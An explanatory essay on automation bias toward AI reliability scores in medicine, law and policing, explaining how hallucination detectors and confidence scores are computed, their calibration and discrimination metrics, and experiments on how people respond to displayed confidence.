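# Automation bias toward AI reliability scores in high-stakes use

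## What reliability indicators are, and what automation bias is

A reliability indicator is an automated signal, attached to an AI system's output, of how likely that output is to be correct. In hospitals, law offices, courts and police forces, these signals appear as percentages, risk scores, ticks and match scores. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated signal instead of checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Any benefit from an indicator depends on how people respond to it, and psychologists have studied responses to automated signals since the 1990s.

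An image classifier might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and print "87%" beside the label. The diagnosis is the output, and the confidence percentage is the indicator. Either can be wrong while the other is right.

Another example is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that summarises a patient's record. A second program gives the summary a hallucination-risk score of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hallucination is a statement from an AI model that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. Two detectors from 2026 show where such a score can come from. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) feeds a small neural network the probabilities that the language model gave, at each step, to the word fragment in the text and to its leading alternatives. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* by Badu (2026) instead uses the model's internal activity, measuring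 how its representation of the text changes from one layer of the network to the next. Neither detector looks anything up, so the score describes the model's behaviour and doesn't establish whether a statement in the summary, such as that the patient takes warfarin, is true.

A legal research tool might place a "verified" mark beside a cited case once its software has found that case in a database. The lawyer needs the case to exist and to support the point in the brief, but the mark may show only that it exists. In face matching, a police force submits a photograph, and the software outputs a name with a score of 0.93. The score measures how similar two images are on the software's own scale, so 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person.

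### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Flight computers had taken over fuel calculations, navigation and fault detection, partly because so many accidents were traced to human error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the computers were also causing new errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios designed to give them chances to make such errors. They described the underlying habit as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later work, such as *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, repeats this wording.

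Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong signal without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because no signal pointed to it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. During the flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

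The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

The students showed this bias even though they underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. So people can show the bias without overestimating a machine, and a label reading "this tool can make mistakes" may change little, since these students already knew that. The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The exact rates come from undergraduates in a cubicle and should not be generalized to groups such as airline crews. But anyone judging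 an automated aid has to count the errors it adds as well as the errors it removes, because an average can hide the added ones.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse of automation as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it when it would help. For AI outputs, the similar terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output. Experiments with displayed scores have also produced under-reliance. Automation complacency is a related term for poor monitoring of a system that people believe is working. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that they overlap heavily and share the same mechanisms of attention and decision, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the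 terms interchangeably.

Medicine took up the idea through clinical decision support, software that offers clinicians a diagnosis, a warning or a treatment suggestion. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare and found Skitka's pattern again, with most research showing better performance overall but people often failing to recognise the new errors. When they pooled the comparable studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no advice. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make the bias more likely, and various measures can reduce it but none reliably removes it.

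Much of that evidence predates current AI. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, to see what had changed. In their account, trust and limited attention still matter, but so do a person's expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort of verifying an output. They also cite an earlier review's finding that the more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less they examine it. Generative AI may make this worse, because fluent and assured prose can convey more confidence than the content warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls that concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

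The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including medical diagnostics. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The bias's strength and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance and encouraging them to think slowly, since first impressions of a system shape later behaviour.

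The effort finding seems to me the most directly applicable to professional work. Correcting an annotation takes seconds, while retrieving and reading a court judgment or going back through a patient's notes takes much longer.

### Why an indicator is a special case

A user who doubts an ordinary aid can check another source. Skitka's students could check the gauges, and a radiologist can check the image. A reliability indicator is meant to show people when they need to make that check. Someone who trusts a diagnosis too much may still check it sometimes, but someone who trusts a low risk score too much has lost the prompt to check. People then over-rely on the safeguard that was meant to keep them from over-relying on the output.

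*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) examined prescribing software, which has much the same structure. Warnings about dangerous doses add a layer of safety as long as the prescriber keeps checking doses. Once the prescriber treats the absence of a warning as approval, the software is the only safeguard left.

Automation bias is especially dangerous when a system raises no alarm or reassures the user. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites earlier work reporting that the bias was strongest when the system's output indicated that a case was normal. A low risk score gives the same kind of reassurance. The article also describes how a usually reliable system can keep predicting a low risk of malignancy with high confidence when given an unfamiliar kind of input, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives.

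People can make both omission and commission errors with reliability indicators. A lawyer who doesn't check a false citation because it carried no flag makes an omission error. A detective who treats a high face-match score as an identification, despite an alibi, makes a commission error. A clinician who discards the AI's correct diagnosis because the software flagged it also makes a commission error, though a less obvious one. Over-relying on the indicator leads the clinician to under-rely on the AI's output.

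An indicator also doesn't provide a second opinion in the way that a colleague does. Scores that come from the model's own probabilities inherit its blind spots, and Badu points out that a language model may produce a wrong name with little sign of uncertainty. A detector based on uncertainty will tend to miss such errors, which look just like correct statements to a reader.

### One hundred outputs

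A small example helps explain the terms used to judge an indicator. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. An indicator gives each output a risk score and flags as suspect any whose score crosses a set threshold.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 (false alarms) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

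The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 20%. A false alarm is a correct output that is flagged, and a miss is a wrong output that isn't. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 60% (15 of 25). Recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged, here 75% (15 of 20).

The unflagged row matters most for automation bias. Five of its 75 outputs are wrong, or one in fifteen, which is much better than one in five but far from a guarantee that an unflagged output is correct.

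Whether the indicator helps depends on what people did before they had it. Assume that reviewers recognise every error in the outputs they check. An office with time for only 25 checks would find five errors by picking outputs at random, but finds 15 by checking the flagged ones. An office that used to check all 100 outputs and now checks only those flagged by the same software finds 15 errors instead of 20.

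The base rate changes the meaning of a flag as well. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of correct outputs that receive a flag, which is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same but only four outputs in 100 are wrong, the indicator flags three of them along with 12 correct ones. Precision drops to 20%, so most of the flags staff follow up will be false alarms. If 60 in 100 are wrong, precision rises to 90%, but 15 of the 50 unflagged outputs are wrong, so the absence of a flag provides almost no reassurance. Variation on this scale is realistic. Across the tasks in the *HALT* test collection, the share of hallucinated answers ranges from roughly 30% to 95%, and Shapiro and colleagues apply one cut-off to all of them. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

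That cut-off, called the threshold, is the score at which an organisation treats an output differently, by flagging it, withholding it or sending it to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs that go out without being withheld or reviewed. In the table, coverage is 75% if all flagged outputs go to a reviewer. Suppose the office sets a stricter threshold, which catches 18 of the 20 wrong outputs but also flags 30 of the 80 correct ones. Recall rises to 90%, while precision falls to 37.5% and coverage to 52%. The office misses two wrong outputs instead of five, but gets 20 more false alarms.

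Two further terms, calibration and discrimination, describe the score itself, before anyone chooses a threshold. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. People confuse the two, but a score can have one without the other. If 80 of 100 outputs were correct, an indicator that showed "80% confident" on all of them would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the 20 wrong ones. A score of 55% on every correct output and 54% on every wrong one would separate them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

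Developers commonly measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation (Badu reports 75.5% for PoP on one benchmark). Developers often measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bands by predicted risk, compare the predicted risk in each band with the observed error rate, and average the gaps.

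### What the developers warn about

Developers of hallucination detectors have themselves warned about over-trust. Shapiro and colleagues describe HALT as an aid to human verification, not a replacement for it, because any imperfect detector will flag some faithful outputs and miss some hallucinations. They caution against using HALT, or any current hallucination detector, where people may take a low score as a guarantee of correctness. In safety-critical settings, they want humans to review "flagged and unflagged outputs alike".

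Badu also warns that a low risk score is no guarantee, especially in legal and clinical work, and names automation bias as a risk of automated detectors. He adds that aggressive thresholds may suppress valid but unusual responses or "rare factual assertions". For example, a detector that has learned what ordinary faithful text looks like may flag a correct remark about a rare disease because such remarks are uncommon.

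Neither paper tests these cautions. Both evaluate software against labelled datasets, but neither studies how readers respond to a score, and Badu does not count how many rare truths a strict threshold removes. Support for the claim about over-trust comes from older research on automation and from experiments with people who see scores.

Following the advice also takes a lot of staff time. If staff review unflagged outputs as carefully as flagged ones, the office in the example is back to 100 checks, and the indicator can only change the order in which staff do them. Badu lists the cost of human verification among the problems with hallucinations in the introduction, but says in the closing remarks that human review is still necessary.

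## Finding out what a score measures

A low risk score is a reason to skip a check only if the software gives high scores to the errors that matter. That depends on how the software computes the score, which users can seldom tell from the label on the screen. A score labeled "confidence" may come from word probabilities, from the model's own estimate, from a comparison with a document or from a second model, and each method misses different errors.

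To compare them, suppose a hospital's language model summarises a discharge letter and writes that the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day, when the letter says 3 mg. The model makes this mistake every time it summarises the letter, perhaps because 5 mg is far more common in its training text.

### Scores taken from the model itself

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. Many scores summarise the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. A common one is perplexity:

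perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. The perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 100%, and 2 if every token has a probability of 50%.

HALT, one of the detectors described earlier, uses the probabilities in order instead of averaging them. Shapiro and colleagues found that the order carries information. HALT reached 0.67 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while methods based on averages reached at most 0.43. To check whether HALT was merely picking out long answers, they also tested length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. Each language model needs its own trained version of HALT, so a vendor who changes the underlying model should give the customer new test results.

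Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to choose particular words. If the model gives "5" a probability of 97% when it generates the dose, the warfarin error looks as safe as a correct sentence. Badu notes that the opposite also happens. When several phrasings would work equally well, the probability is spread across them, so a harmless choice of style looks like doubt about the facts.

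Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation and works with any chatbot. But the number is also generated text, and the process that produced "5 mg" can easily produce "95%" after it, whether or not the dose is right. Lawyers have had the same problem with chatbots that cite non-existent cases with complete confidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. On one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 58%, compared with 68% to 69% for three methods that compare repeated answers.

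Those methods put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 mg daily" and "three milligrams a day" count as the same answer. In its simplest form it is

*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Five answers with one meaning give 0, and a four-to-one split gives 0.50. The warfarin error scores 0, the lowest possible risk, because the model repeats it every time. Disagreement is a sign of guessing, but a mistake that the model makes consistently produces no disagreement, however many answers the software collects.

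Repetition also takes time. Badu measured about 120 milliseconds per token for semantic entropy with five answers, compared with 24 milliseconds for ordinary generation. The benefit varies a good deal. Badu obtained an AUROC of 74.1% for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and colleagues got averages of between 59% and 66% across several question-answering datasets, depending on the model.

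A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany wrong answers. Badu's PoP is a probe. Probes produced some of the best results in Li and colleagues' comparison, but they were uneven. One probe, SAPLMA, reached 93% on Llama-3.1-8B's calls to software tools but only 67% on its summaries.

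A probe detects errors that resemble those in its training examples. If the model's activations for the wrong dose look like those for a correctly copied one, the probe can't detect the error. Badu adds that his results show a correlation between activations and errors, and that severe changes in the kind of input may spoil the calibration. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed commercial model can't build one.

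### Scores that use a source or a second model

None of these methods uses the discharge letter. Software that compares the summary with the letter has a good chance of catching the warfarin error, since the two doses contradict each other. Such software typically uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another. It cannot detect an error in the letter itself, so a summary that faithfully repeated a wrong dose would pass. A summary that left out the warfarin could also pass, because the letter would support every statement in it.

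Strict comparison also flags true statements that the source doesn't mention. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A human annotator labelled 900 answers from three small language models for factual correctness, and a second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed. An entailment model then compared every answer with a short reference answer. By the paper's counts, the model missed only 6 of the 401 wrong answers but flagged 468 of the 499 correct ones. Many correct answers contained true details that were absent from the reference.

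Whether that counts as a failure depends on the task. In a summary of a patient's record, a true statement that isn't in the record may well deserve a flag. An answer to an open question doesn't have to stay within a source, and a detector that flags nearly everything doesn't help staff decide what to check.

A second language model, called a judge, can grade the output. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, under different instructions. One instruction was about whether the reference answer supported the output, and another was to object only to contradictions and false details. The percentages below come from adding up their error counts across the three sets of answers.

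| Judge | Instruction | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support in the reference | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support in the reference | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 11% | 14% |

A product could display a "hallucination risk" score based on either instruction, and the buyer would not know that the wording alone had changed GPT-5.4's false alarms fivefold. With the instruction about factual correctness, the two judges still missed about one in eight wrong answers.

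Good writing can also mislead a judge. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 40 rare medical cases, from which clinicians removed more and more of the telling clues. Two language models wrote diagnoses with explanations, and a panel of two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored them. The panel scored 142 answers at 0.25 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Four model judges were then given the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis, and graded these failed answers. A grade of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

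| Judge | Failed answers with a valid grade | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

In one case, the reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia (a blocked stomach outlet), but the final answer was duodenal atresia (a blockage slightly further along the gut). The automated judges gave this answer full marks, but the experts gave it zero. The quality of the writing was little help in spotting such failures. With the fewest clues, diagnostic precision fell to 0.45, while the experts still rated GPT-4o-mini's communication at 0.88.

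These judges are small or old by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may do better. The set also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often the judges would reject a good answer. Since the experts scored seven aspects of each answer, some of the 142 may have failed on their reasoning rather than their diagnosis. Even so, the judges were given the correct diagnosis, which no judge would have in a clinic.

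Weak judges also affect the research on detectors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label which answers in their comparison were hallucinations, so a detector's AUROC partly measures its agreement with GPT-4o-mini. Other studies label an answer wrong when it shares too few words with a reference answer. A detector can then look better or worse depending on how long the model's answers are.

### Calibration error and AUROC

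For *n* outputs in bands of similar confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of outputs in band *k*, *c*ₖ is their average stated confidence and *a*ₖ is the share that are correct. An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

For AUROC, let *W* be the risk score of a random wrong output and *C* that of a random correct one. Then

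AUROC = P(*W* > *C*) + ½ P(*W* = *C*)

so that a tie counts as half a success. The calculation uses only the order of the scores. Halving every risk score would leave AUROC unchanged while ruining the calibration.

Suppose two products score the same 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 outputs | marked 78%, 390 correct | marked 60%, 300 correct |
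| The other 500 | marked 82%, 410 correct | marked 100%, 500 correct |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 53% | 81% |

Both products are perfectly calibrated. Checking the 500 lower-scoring outputs from Product B finds all 200 errors. Doing the same with Product A finds 110, compared with about 100 from checking 500 at random.

A score can even have a low ECE and rank outputs in the wrong order. For example, half the outputs might have a confidence of 81% and be right 90% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 89% and are right 80% of the time. With ten bands of equal width, a common choice, both groups fall in the band from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and average accuracy there are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. Bands narrow enough to separate the two groups would give an ECE of 0.09.

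Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a score is calibrated on test data in which half the outputs are wrong, an output it marks as 30% likely to be wrong has a risk of only about 4.5% in an office where one output in ten is wrong. This assumes that wrong and correct outputs otherwise score as they did in the test, in which case AUROC wouldn't change. A vendor's AUROC may therefore still hold in a new workplace where the percentages on the screen are no longer accurate, although a change in the kind of work can make both inaccurate.

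### PoP's figures in use

Badu measured an AUROC of 75.5% for PoP on TruthfulQA. He cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.031 by Platt scaling, which passes the raw score through an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled data. Because the curve always rises, scaling changes the percentages but not the order of the outputs, so PoP got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the coefficients given in the paper, the formula confines the calibrated score to between 0.47 and 0.75. If the software follows the formula as printed, users would see only percentages in that range, and no statement could receive a low risk score.

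At the chosen threshold, PoP has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 74.5%. Applying these figures elsewhere requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that PoP flags. If half the test answers were wrong, then for every 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, PoP would flag 74.5 of the wrong ones. Its precision implies about 27.4 false alarms among the correct ones, a rate of about 27%.

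If the detector checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, it flags an average of 74.5 wrong outputs and 247 correct ones. Staff therefore receive about 321 flags, and only 23% of the flagged outputs are wrong, far below the advertised precision of 73%. Of the 679 unflagged outputs, 25.5 (3.8%) are wrong.

An error rate of 3.8% may sound tolerable, but documents contain many statements. If a medical summary or legal memo has 40 unflagged statements and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is wrong, at the more exact rate of 3.76%, is

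1 − (1 − 0.0376)⁴⁰ ≈ 78%.

Errors in real documents probably cluster, because one misread page can produce several. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer documents, with more in each.

The assumption that half the test answers were wrong affects the estimate of wasted checking much more than the estimate of missed errors. Valjakka and colleagues found 30.6% of answers wrong on their sample of TruthfulQA, with models of similar size. If that were the true share in Badu's test, the false-alarm rate would be 12%, and 41% of flagged outputs in the workplace would be wrong instead of 23%. The error rate among unflagged outputs would fall only from 3.8% to 3.1%.

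PoP comes from a single-author preprint, and Badu tested it on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. He kept 15% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about 123, for the final test. With one answer per question and half of them wrong, sampling error could move the recall by around 11 points either way. The test is therefore too small to establish PoP's lead over an entailment model, which reached 74.8%. Badu also says that PoP loses less than 3.5 points of AUROC on other models and datasets, but his results include a loss of 4.3.

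### Frontier models in 2026

The detector studies described so far all scored answers from fairly small models. Shapiro and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, as did Li and colleagues in selected runs. These studies cannot show how well HALT, PoP or semantic entropy would work on the strongest commercial systems, whose makers usually keep the internals closed. Most evidence on those systems comes from asking them how confident they are.

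ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some concerned mental pictures of moving objects, some precise arithmetic and some the exact words of well-known books. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The study used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

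Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so being new and from a leading company doesn't guarantee a good score. According to the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. However, the top two models tied to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the random guesser, which is stronger evidence that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated.

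Results are much worse on harder questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026 for a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46%. An outside investigation suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in the key are wrong, but that seems too little to explain calibration errors this large across the whole test. The two models that matched a careful human on one set of questions were badly overconfident on another, so calibration depends on the task as well as the model.

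*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a gap-filling task from a test of reasoning with proofs. At the highest confidence level, where a user is most tempted to skip the check, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude, but 0.12 for Gemini. The averages don't show this difference. Most of the other models were severely overconfident at the highest level.

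A model's score can also depend on whether it receives irrelevant documents along with the relevant ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about an invented set of financial papers. When he gave them only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of the questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 each answered 89% correctly. When he mixed in irrelevant documents, accuracy fell for all six models, most sharply for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped from 85% to 68%. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

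A simpler test, of chart reading, shows how a nearly constant confidence score can look well calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right 84.3% of the time. Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3 with the same accuracy as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that reported 98 on every task would look well calibrated on easy charts but badly overconfident on hard documents. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, ran the study alone. His own audit found that several conclusions depend on the automated grading, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

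Stated confidence can still help with ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the rest. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance, especially since the model had already left out problems with low probabilities. But they put a success and a failure in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

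### What to demand of a vendor

A buyer should first ask how the software computes the score and what counted as "wrong" in the test labels. If the labels recorded whether a source document supported each answer, the test result does not show how well the score detects factual errors. The vendor should also name the language model and the threshold used for each figure, and repeat the test when either changes.

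The test should use the buyer's own material. At a hospital, clinicians would label several hundred outputs from the hospital's own records without seeing the score. Performance on trivia questions is little guide to performance on discharge letters, even though public benchmarks are cheaper to use. The local test also supplies the base rate, which is needed to interpret both the precision and the displayed percentages.

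Results by subgroup matter because an average can hide a group for which the score barely works. In a hospital, the groups might be rare diseases, children or letters written in a second language; in a law office, areas of law with few published cases. Results should also be broken down by difficulty. In Sánchez's buried documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 92% of questions that needed two linked look-ups and 38% of those that needed five. The vendor should state how many wrong outputs each group contained, since a recall of 100% means little if the group had only three errors.

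The most important figure is the error rate among unflagged outputs, because people will be inclined to accept them. Vendors who quote only precision and recall omit this rate, but it is easy to calculate from those two figures once the base rate is known. The buyer can also measure it directly by having an expert fully check a random sample of unflagged outputs. Four errors in a sample of 100 would put the true rate between about 1% and 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the expert would have to check about 300 outputs and find no errors. This sampling has to continue after the purchase, because staff who check only flagged outputs will never find the errors that the software missed.

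## How the public uses a displayed score

A score that passes every test a buyer sets can still do harm if people misread it. In most experiments on how people read confidence scores, members of the public solve puzzles, answer quiz questions or judge whether strangers are lying, with help from an AI. These tasks are very different from decisions made in a hospital or courtroom. But researchers control what the score shows and know the right answer to every question, so they can count both the wrong outputs people accept and the correct ones they reject.

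### High, medium and low confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 adults attempt 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers. They then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was scripted to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on the other ten. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles, so the advice was mediocre but more accurate than the average participant.

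On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and on the other five it was "medium". The paper calls the eight labels "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated", but "matched" and "mismatched" are clearer for single labels because calibration normally describes a score's record over many outputs.

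Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers on the puzzles with matched labels, and by 2 points on those with mismatched labels. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated the odds of automation bias and of what they call conservatism bias, the tendency to reject correct advice.

| | Matched labels | Mismatched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Automation-bias odds | 0.14 | 0.46 |
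| Conservatism-bias odds | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Among people who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the automation-bias odds are the number who ended up wrong divided by the number who kept the right answer. Odds of 0.14 mean that 14 people ended up wrong for every 100 who kept the right answer, or about 12% of the group. Odds of 0.46 mean that about 32% ended up wrong.

Among people who first answered wrong and then saw correct advice, the conservatism odds compare those who stayed wrong with those who ended up right. About 35% stayed wrong when the labels were matched, compared with about 86% when they were mismatched. These percentages are approximate because the published formula divides the odds of one outcome by the odds of the other, rather than dividing the numbers of people.

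Both automation-bias odds are below 1, so most people who began with the right answer kept it, even when the wrong advice was labeled "high confidence". Mismatched labels did more harm by leading people to reject good advice. This danger is less familiar, and a hospital or law office could easily overlook it because an ignored correct suggestion leaves little trace.

The odds show that people followed the labels, but not that they could tell a good label from a bad one. Wrong advice always carried "low" when the label was matched and "high" when it was mismatched, so the automation-bias odds are 0.14 for both matched and low-confidence labels, and 0.46 for both mismatched and high-confidence labels. Participants rated the matched advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 on a four-point scale compared with 2.09. The paper suggests that they sensed the difference, but they may just have recognised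 some of the right solutions once they saw them.

The gain of 20 points also needs careful interpretation, because "high" always meant right and "low" always meant wrong on the matched puzzles. No real score separates right from wrong advice perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports an average AUROC of 79% for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task.

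No one in the experiment used a system with consistently good labels. Each participant saw all 20 puzzles, and the label was right on only 8 of the 15 where it was "high" or "low", hardly better than chance. The 20 points were therefore measured on the puzzles where an almost useless indicator was right. The puzzles also differed between the conditions and came in a fixed order, so their difficulty may explain part of the result. All the advice had labels, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

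### Judging confidence from the text

Many chatbots display no score, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

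That hidden probability was a fairly good guide, with an AUROC of 75% to 78%, depending on the model. The participants' own estimates had an AUROC of only 59% to 60%, which is not much better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the true accuracy than the model's probabilities were. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

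The discrimination gap is the more convincing of these findings. The researchers deliberately picked questions with a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to better answers from a chatbot would look overconfident on these questions, even if their expectations were reasonable for daily use. But overestimating the models' average accuracy would not stop people from ranking good answers above bad ones.

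A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the opening phrase was more confident. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, confident paragraph beside a low score may well therefore cancel out some of the score's effect, though the experiment didn't test that combination.

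The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's hidden confidence. Both gaps were smaller in this subset, so people can use wording that accurately reflects the model's doubt. But participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

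A score helps a person decide when to look for more evidence, but knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. The score can improve the final decision only if more evidence is available and the person has time to find it.

### Scores that changed little

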